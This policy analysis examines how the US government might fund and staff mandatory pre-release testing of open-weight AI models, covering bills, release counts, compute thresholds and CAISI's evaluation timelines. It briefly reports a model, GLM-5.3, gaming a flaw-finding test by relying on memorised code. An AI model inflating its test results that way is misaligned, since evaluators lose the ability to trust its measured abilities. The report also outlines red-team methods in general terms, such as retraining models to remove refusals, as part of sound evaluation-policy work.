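# Paying for and staffing mandatory government evaluation of open-weight AI models before release

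## What would mandatory pre-release evaluation ask of government?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) in China all publish weights, as do many others. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. The developer of a closed, or hosted, model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model over the internet.

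Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before its weights go public. Testers try to find out, for instance, whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how much effort it takes to get past the refusals its developer trained into it. Two government bodies already do this work with developers who agree to it: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that has gone by CAISSI since autumn 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Under a mandate, the law would define a class of covered models, and developers would have to submit those models for evaluation before publishing them.

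The money to pay evaluators could come from user fees or appropriations. User fees are charges that regulated companies pay toward the cost of the agency that reviews them. American drug companies have paid them since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), and in return the Food and Drug Administration accepts deadlines for its reviews. Appropriations are public money that a legislature grants an agency, usually for one year at a time.

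### Why timing matters more for open weights

Suppose a tester finds, three weeks after launch, that a model gives real help with an attack on a power grid. If the developer hosts the model, it can add a filter the same afternoon, close suspicious accounts, or take the model offline. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from August, mentions one such shutdown, of two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model.

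None of those steps affects copies on other people's computers. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Releasing a safer second version does not change copies of the first, and a user with fairly modest hardware can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing requests.

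Once an open-weight model is published, an evaluation's findings can't change very much. For a hosted model, a late evaluation is a nuisance, but the government could finish the tests after letting the developer launch provisionally. Doing the same for an open-weight model would defeat most of the mandate's purpose, because the weights would already be public. A late finding would still have some value as a warning, since defenders could patch their software and evaluators could look harder at the developer's next model.

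According to Hedlin, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Hedlin is right to worry about how short this lag is, but it also eases the problem a little, because evaluators who have tested the best closed models have some months' notice of what will soon be downloadable and may have suitable tests ready.

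### The law in December 2026

No law in force in the United States makes a developer wait for a government test. The closest thing to an official review period comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government early access to certain models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider allowing for an access period of up to 30 days in their release schedules. The original proposal was 90 days. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version had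 the shorter window.

The government's use of the 30 days is less clear. Taft describes a security review of the model. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) describes officials using the models for scanning, apparently of federal systems, which would give defenders a head start as well as test the model. Both accounts could be true, but an agency needs different staff to find security holes in its own networks with a powerful model than to decide whether the public should have that model.

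The order is about cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The threshold is also classified. The White House finished the accompanying framework by its deadline in early August but would not publish it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) discussed what outsiders did not know about it.

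Conner fairly calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order itself disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. But industry executives told Ramkumar's newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards, and OpenAI held back its latest tools while officials completed the framework.

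The framework does not cover open-weight models. People familiar with it told Ramkumar that only the makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are asked to submit them, and that American open models are exempt. Chinese and French open models do not fit that description either. The United States therefore has early testing only for models that a developer can still withdraw after release. Starting with closed models is practical because they are the most capable, but the exemption leaves almost nothing on which to build a mandate for open weights.

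The second voluntary instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. They have until 31 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also note this deadline in *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter *Transformer*. Meta and Nvidia both publish open weights, so the Accord covers some open-weight developers. However, the auditors are private firms that the companies choose.

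The EU AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some documentation duties. But if a model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though the developer doesn't have to wait for an official test before release. American state laws tend to take a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish their own safety frameworks, which costs a government little and requires hardly any testers.

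### Four bills that would go further

Congress has four relevant proposals in front of it, one of them in two versions. None is law.

| Proposal | Who tests | Does release wait for the result? | Open weights | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Energy Department | Developer must take part in the programme; no pass mark | Covered by name | No fee or appropriation |
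| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026) | Private verifiers with a federal licence | No | Covered | Developers retain the verifiers; no fee or appropriation in the official summary |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision, December 2026) | Private verifiers | No binding federal standard to meet; government can block a dangerous model | No special rule reported | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, December 2026) | Private verifiers | Yes, developer needs approval | No special rule reported | None reported |
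| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, discussion draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, tests come before use | No special rule reported | None reported |

Only two of these would have the government do the testing itself. The older is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to open a programme of "standardized and classified" testing. The department would have to run adversarial tests with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, write a formal report for each participant, develop containment protocols, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates after that. Ninety days is very little time to hire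 testers that skilled, let alone ones with security clearances. A year after the bill's introduction, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three 2026 bills. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised civil penalties and emergency powers in an outline published on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would start only after 18 months,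 a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem, but an evaluator with few staff might need at least that long to prepare.

Resident evaluators make sense for a handful of large American firms. It is less clear how they would work for a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris that publishes its weights online. Testing before internal use also adds work, because companies never release some of the models they use in-house.

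The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would have private "independent verification organizations" do the testing. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the most detail. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had flagged the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This design would greatly reduce the government's share of the work, but the officials who approve testing plans would still need to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

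The MONITOR Act is the clearest on whether a model's release must wait for government approval. Senator Schiff announced it on 3 December in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires approval before any release of an advanced model. They add that it would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does.

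The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not make clear whether developers must wait for testing to finish before they release a model. It forbids anyone to deploy a system above its threshold without taking part in the programme and handing over materials on request, which may include the code, training data and weights. The penalty is at least $1 million a day. Nothing in the text requires the model to pass or the department to finish its evaluation before release. A developer that had handed over everything and was still waiting for its report could plausibly claim to be in compliance and publish. The department could equally read "participate" to mean staying in the programme until testing is complete. The ambiguity would be tolerable for hosted models, but for open weights it determines whether the bill creates a pre-release check at all.

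The July FRONTIER Act would not require developers to withhold a model's weights until a verifier had assessed it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the largest developers would retain a verifier for continuous assessment, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model, provisionally for 45 days or by a final order for 90, and could renew the suspension only on a new finding. Such an order works well against a hosted model, but if the weights were already published, it would bind the developer without stopping existing copies from running. The verifier might still catch the danger before publication, because it could look at the developer's records at any time.

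That is odd, because the same bill's definitions account for open weights. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy and modify, and the July text lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change big enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly counts the release of an open-source system as deployment.

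Both bills set the same threshold, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, but they differ over which developers above it are covered. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would include Meta and probably exclude Mistral. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no size test, and it counts as a developer anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold for commercial use. Because people download open weights to modify them, this definition, read literally, could turn the users of one large open-weight release into dozens of new developers, each with a duty to take part before releasing its own version.

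### What the bills provide for money

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill contains no fee or appropriation to fund evaluation. It mentions funding only where it instructs the Energy Department to suggest, in its plan for a permanent framework, any "additional funding" that may be necessary. Until Congress provided that money, the department would have to staff the testing from its existing budget. The bill's fines would not help, because federal penalties generally go to the Treasury rather than to the agency that imposes them.

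The summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists nine sections, none of which includes a fee or an appropriation for the new Under Secretary either. Developers would presumably pay for the assessments, since they must hire the verifiers. The drafters evidently saw the danger in companies directly paying the bodies that judge them, because the bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers remain independent. With a user fee, the company instead pays the agency and has no say in who does the review.

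Hashim and colleagues mention neither fees nor budgets for the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act or the revised FRONTIER Act, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs mentioned neither when it announced the SAFE outline. An earlier draft from Trahan and Obernolte would have authorised a yearly sum for CAISI, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Bills often create a duty and leave the funding to a later vote. This is riskier than usual when models need evaluation before release, because an underfunded evaluator either delays every developer in the queue or approves models without adequate scrutiny.

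### Arrivals and completions

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one blueprint for regulation, argues that mandatory evaluation constrains releases only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. The institute thinks government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry "at the current scale of roughly five frontier labs", but open-weight developers are more numerous and more international than those frontier labs.

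Whether mandatory evaluation would work depends on how many covered models arrive in a year and how many evaluations the evaluators can finish in that time. If, hypothetically, 30 models arrived each year and evaluators finished 24, six models would be waiting at the end of the first year and twelve at the end of the second. The backlog would keep growing until the government hired more evaluators, shortened the tests or narrowed the law. Congress would largely determine the number of covered models by setting the computing threshold and deciding how to treat modified versions and whether to cover internal use. The number of evaluations completed would depend on how long each one takes, how many qualified people the government can employ, and who pays them.

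## How many open-weight models would need evaluation each year?

Developers published at least 76 notable open-weight language models between 6 December 2025 and 5 December 2026. How many models a mandate would have applied to depends almost entirely on how it defined a covered model. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in two of the bills before Congress would probably have covered none, while a rule that included every set of weights anyone uploaded would have covered hundreds of thousands.

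Most of the 76 come from Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, an online gallery in which the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka records the size, design, licence and date of language models. It has 74 entries dated between 6 December 2025 and 17 October 2026, the day of its last update. Two large models came out later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

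| Developer | Releases | Over 300 billion parameters | Models and dates (2026 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5 | 5 | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), K2.6 (20 Apr), K2.7 Code (12 Jun), K3 (27 Jul), K3.1 Pro (4 Nov) |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | GLM-4.7 (22 Dec 2025), GLM-5 (11 Feb), GLM-5.1 (7 Apr), GLM-5.2 (17 Jun), GLM-5.3-Flash (26 Aug) |
| Xiaomi | 5 | 5 | MiMo-V2-Flash (16 Dec 2025), MiMo-V2.5 and V2.5-Pro (22 Apr), MiMo-V2.6 Flash and Pro (21 Sep) |
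| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | 1 | Qwen3.5 (16 Feb), Qwen3.6 in two sizes (15 and 22 Apr), Qwen3.8 27B (14 Aug), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (26 Aug) |
| Nvidia | 5 | 1 | Nemotron 3 Super (11 Mar), Nano 4B (16 Mar), Ultra (4 Jun), 3.5 Lightning (11 Aug), 3.5 Super VL (15 Oct) |
| Google | 5 | 0 | Gemma 4 in four sizes (2 Apr), Gemma 4 12B (3 Jun) |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (24 Apr), V4.1-Flash (10 Sep) |
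| Ant Group (InclusionAI) | 3 | 2 | Ling 2.5 (15 Feb), Ling 2.6 (23 Apr), Ling 3.0 Flash (4 Aug) |
| MiniMax | 3 | 1 | M2.5 (12 Feb), M2.7 (18 Mar), M3 (13 Jun) |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | Muse Glimmer (10 Aug), Muse Spark Open (15 Oct) |
| Tencent | 2 | 1 | Hy3-preview (23 Apr), Hy4-preview (28 Aug) |
| StepFun | 2 | 1 | Step 3.5 Flash (1 Feb), Step-5 Preview (20 Sep) |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | Ergo (1 Dec) |
| Mistral | 1 | 0 | Small 4 (16 Mar) |
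| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None since gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| 21 others | 29 | 5 | Includes Cohere, IBM, Poolside, Thinking Machines Lab and Aleph Alpha |
| Total | 76 | 31 | |

This is an undercount, because the gallery is a selection that leaves out some important models. It omits Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks as the best open-weight model at hacking tasks. It also omits Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, though LongCat-2.0 belongs in the count only if its weights are public. The count may also include two models that are not fully open, since the gallery gives no licence for Step-5 Preview or Fireworks AI's Ember-1.

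Entries can also be late. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) shows that Xiaomi's trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.5-Pro was added three weeks after its release, and a smaller Meituan model more than three months after. The record is therefore probably least complete for the last weeks of the year.

### Who has cut back

The gallery lists no open-weight releases from OpenAI or xAI since August 2025, and none from Meta between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Glimmer in August 2026. A dataset from the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API, which lets outside software use a hosted model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory, presumably Meta, returned to open weights over the summer.

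Alibaba has partly retreated from releasing open weights. It still often publishes small and medium-sized models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only, and the table has only one Alibaba release above 300 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 in February. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on 19 July, but by mid-October the gallery had only much smaller versions. Mistral looks less active than it is because its 673-billion-parameter Large 3 came out on 2 December 2025, four days too early for this window.

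The field is still large. The table covers 35 developers of open models, while Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers of closed ones. Interconnects also says that adoption of open models is heavily concentrated, so a mandate limited to a few popular developers would cover most of the use. However, someone planning an attack could pick an unpopular model outside the mandate.

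### The same year under different definitions

| Definition of a covered model | Models in the year |
|---|---|
| Every upload to a model hub | Hundreds of thousands |
| Every notable release | 76 |
| Every release from the 14 larger developers in the table | 47 |
| New base models from those developers | About 33 |
| More than 300 billion parameters | 31 |
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | Roughly 5 to 10 |
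| New high score for open weights | About 10 |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Probably none |

Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish weights, hosted more than a million models in 2025. Many are copies of someone else's model, compressed to run on a cheaper machine or retrained for a narrow task. For example, BTL-3, by a small company named Bad Theory Labs, is Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B with an add-on file of under one gigabyte. No government could test every such model, and testing most of them would teach evaluators nothing.

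Going by Raschka's descriptions, 14 of the 47 models reuse the backbone, or basic design, of an earlier release by the same company. Removing them leaves about 33. For example, Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all have the one-trillion-parameter backbone of 2025's Kimi K2. The count would fall further, to 29, if different sizes launched on the same day, such as the four Gemmas of 2 April, were counted as one model.

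Reasoning versions, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, can double the count again. Ant Group released the reasoning model Ring 2.5 alongside Ling 2.5, and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists the pair as one item. A law that treated each downloadable file as a model would require two evaluations.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good reason not to exempt all updates of this sort, even though an evaluator who has tested the original already knows most of the design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to do tasks well. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scores about 44, according to Raschka's gallery, and K3.1 Pro scored 55, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

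Moonshot also cut hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so K3's results on hacking tests would not have been a reliable guide to the new model. A rule that covered only new base models would not have required an evaluation of the year's most capable open-weight model.

Modified models released by other companies raise the same problem. Fireworks AI published Ember-1, a retrained version of Kimi K3, eight weeks after the original. NaiveAI changed the attention layers of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and released the result under its own name. The count of 31 includes both. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's rule on modified systems would probably cover each one if the model it was based on was over the threshold.

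It seems most sensible to count only models that set a new high score among open-weight models, because a model weaker than one already online adds little to what an attacker can do. Nine models in the gallery qualify on its current scores: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Step-5 Preview and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro brings the total to ten.

But a general score is a poor guide to any particular danger. GLM-5.3 led open models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. A report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it turning published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Separate lists for cyber and biology would add models to the ten. The evaluator would also need a quick test to identify the record-setters, so the other models would still take some work.

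### What a computing threshold catches

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer knows before training starts whether its model will be covered. Outsiders have a harder time telling which models are covered. Epoch AI finds that developers often disclose too little to estimate training compute directly, so it searches for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations partly by looking for high benchmark scores.

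A common approximation multiplies three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, a small fraction of the total in most large open models. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies about 30 trillion tokens.

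If other developers trained on about as much text as Kimi K2.5 used, a model needs about 56 billion active parameters to pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Five models in the year have at least that many: Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro, Ember-1, Ling 2.5 and Ling 2.6. A few more fall just short, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 55 billion. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, more than five times as many as K2.5. Heavy post-training adds operations that the formula leaves out, so a model could still have reached that level.

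Lower thresholds would soon cover almost every model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions that some regulatory frameworks use 10²³ FLOP. Few people would argue that Soofi S, a German-English model with 3.2 billion active parameters and 26.7 trillion training tokens, needs a national-security review, but the same formula puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times that threshold.

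A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Epoch AI's figures show how far this had already gone by early 2026:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

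GPT-4 is over the European threshold, but the far more capable Kimi K2.5 is under it. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. GPT-5 would fall below 10²⁶ if Epoch AI's estimate is right. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot says Kimi K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. If so, a model of this design that stayed just under 10²⁵ could do what previously took 2.5 × 10²⁵.

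The count of 31 uses size in parameters as a stand-in, which has the same fault. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and scored 33.7 on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen3.8 27B, released eight weeks later, got the same score with 27 billion. The difference in training compute is probably much smaller, since GLM-5.2 has only 40 billion active parameters, but a count of large models would include GLM-5.2 and leave out Qwen3.8 27B. The smaller model is also far easier for an ordinary person to run.

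### Releases come in bunches

Thirty-one large models a year averages one every twelve days, but releases were uneven. The gallery lists no large models for March or May 2026 and six each for April and September. Five of the April models came out between the 20th and the 24th: Kimi K2.6, two versions of MiMo-V2.5, Ling 2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Three smaller models came out in the same five days, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, which outscored four of the five large ones.

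Raschka's gallery has other clusters like this. Six models came out between 10 and 16 February, just before the Lunar New Year holiday, which gives Chinese developers a reason to finish their work. Four came out between 20 and 23 September, all of them large. Competition probably explains some of the clustering, because developers don't want to launch a model a week after a rival has released a better one. In July, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

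A mandate might spread releases out, because developers would have to submit models weeks ahead and could not time launches as precisely. It could equally make the bunching worse if companies rushed to get ahead of rivals in the queue.

### Twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some developers already offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its website and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the weights were on Hugging Face. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers all 2.8 trillion parameters.

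Moonshot had similarly launched Kimi K3 on 16 July (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026) before releasing its weights on 27 July (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a public countdown.

So an evaluator had twelve days with K3.1 Pro, seven of them full working days. Anyone could use the API for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, without asking Moonshot for special access. A government team could have run its standard hacking and biology questions and compared the answers with those of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that had reached the same general score 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

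The API is not enough for the tests that matter most with open weights, though. Evaluators can't retrain a model through an ordinary chat API to see how quickly its refusals disappear, or check whether someone could cheaply restore the hacking skill that Moonshot removed. They also can't be sure that the weights published later will match the model they tested. And an American agency would be unlikely to enter classified test questions into a service run from Beijing. For these tests, the agency would need to have the weights on its own computers before release.

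Twelve days is also well short of the access period of up to 30 days that the June executive order suggests for closed models. Moonshot chose the interval and could eliminate it next time. Meta left a longer gap for Muse Spark, with API access in April and an open version in October. If the two versions are closely related, evaluators had about six months before the open release.

### A working figure of 40

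The calculations in later sections use 40 covered models a year. This is a round number for illustration, not a forecast, but it is close to the number that a mandate aimed at large models would have covered. The gallery has 29 large models up to 17 October. At the same pace, a full year would have about 34, or 36 with GLM-5.3 and LongCat-2.0 included. There were 14 known large releases in the first half of the year and 17 in the second, and MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

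Forty models a year would be about half the notable releases and four times the number of record-setters. That estimate would be much too high under a 10²⁶ threshold, and much too low if every size, reasoning version and outside modification needed its own review. It also depends on foreign developers submitting their models. At least 23 of the 31 large releases came from Chinese companies, and only six came from American companies, including Ember-1, which began as a Chinese model.

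## How long does one evaluation take, and what does it cost?

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 22 days after its release in June 2026. This is the best public guide to how long a government evaluation takes, although CAISI left out some tests that a mandate for open-weight models would require. Most of the cost is staff. Six people working for four weeks would cost roughly $240,000, including the computers they need.

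### From the weights to a report

Evaluators start by getting the weights and enough computers to run them. This was easy for GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had already published it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, to check that they had set the model up properly. Engineers do most of this work. For an evaluation before release, the developer would also have to hand over the weights securely, and the evaluators would have to protect them from theft.

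Next, experts choose the tests. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks that the office focuses on. Some of the tests must be new to the developer. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose. CAISI (2026) used a set that included private tests and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak.

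Finding the set-up that draws out a model's full ability takes more judgement. To attack a network, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. Evaluators have to choose the scaffold, the instructions and how much text the model may produce before they stop it. Machines run the experiments, but someone has to look at each result and decide what to try next. Even small choices can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI did not use a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) expects developers to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it when they assess risks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* skipped this tuning for open models and says it probably underestimated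 them slightly as a result.

The automated tests then take mainly machine time. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt and normally runs ten attempts, which can run at the same time if there are enough servers.

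Biology evaluations are harder to automate. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, which a biologist would have to check. To learn whether the answers would help a beginner do something dangerous, researchers run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The US government's guidance on such studies is still a draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

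Evaluators of an open-weight model must also assume that users can remove its safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. A mandatory evaluation would need to repeat at least the most important tests with the refusals removed.

Reading transcripts, the records of a model's actions and reasoning, is slow but can change how an evaluator interprets a score. In October the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a review of transcripts which found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The memorised code gave the model an early clue in some of these runs and only supported what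 it had already found in others. An evaluator who only counted correct answers would have overestimated GLM-5.3's ability to find new flaws.

The last step is to write the report and get permission to publish it. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The report quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. Part of the delay may have been political. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, citing press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Under a mandate, the evaluator could give the developer its decision as soon as it was ready and publish a report later.

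### What CAISI's turnaround times include

Six published assessments of Chinese models give a rough idea of how long an evaluation takes. The days in this table run from a model's launch to the assessment's publication, so they include time spent on writing and clearance.

| Model | Launch | Tests finished | Published | Days | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | Not stated | 30 Sep 2025 | About 40 from V3.1 | 19 benchmarks of ability, security and censorship | Behind the best US models on almost every test |
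| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | November | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | Eight ability tests, plus censorship | Best Chinese model, behind US leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | April | 1 May 2026 | 7 | Nine ability tests | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 8 July | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 | Nine ability tests, hijacking, and cyber and biology safeguards | Probably the best open-weight model, similar to GPT-5.2 |
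| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 Jul 2026 | Not stated | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 | Two cyber tests | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best closed models |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | Not stated | 17 Sep 2026 | 34 | Cyber ability | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The assessment of the three DeepSeek models included the most tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* does not give a start or finish date, so we know only that CAISI needed at most 40 days for V3.1. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking within November, so the testing took at most 24 days, and at least 12 more passed before publication.

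The evaluation of GLM-5.2 has the best-documented dates. CAISI (2026) gives both the model's release date and the day CAISI finished the work. The 22 days between them included two public holidays and only 14 working days. That is quick for twelve sets of tests, but CAISI already had the tests and had already run most of the American comparison models on at least some of them. The speed is hard to interpret because the report doesn't include the number of people who worked on the evaluation. A team of five working for 14 days would suggest a very different budget from a team of 25.

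The seven-day assessments were much less thorough. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and the model came out on Friday, April 24, which left staff a weekend and four working days before the month ended. The published results cover ability and price but not safeguards. CAISI ran only some of the questions in its main hacking test and estimated the score on the rest. The GLM-5.2 report still used that estimated score in July, so CAISI had apparently not finished the test.

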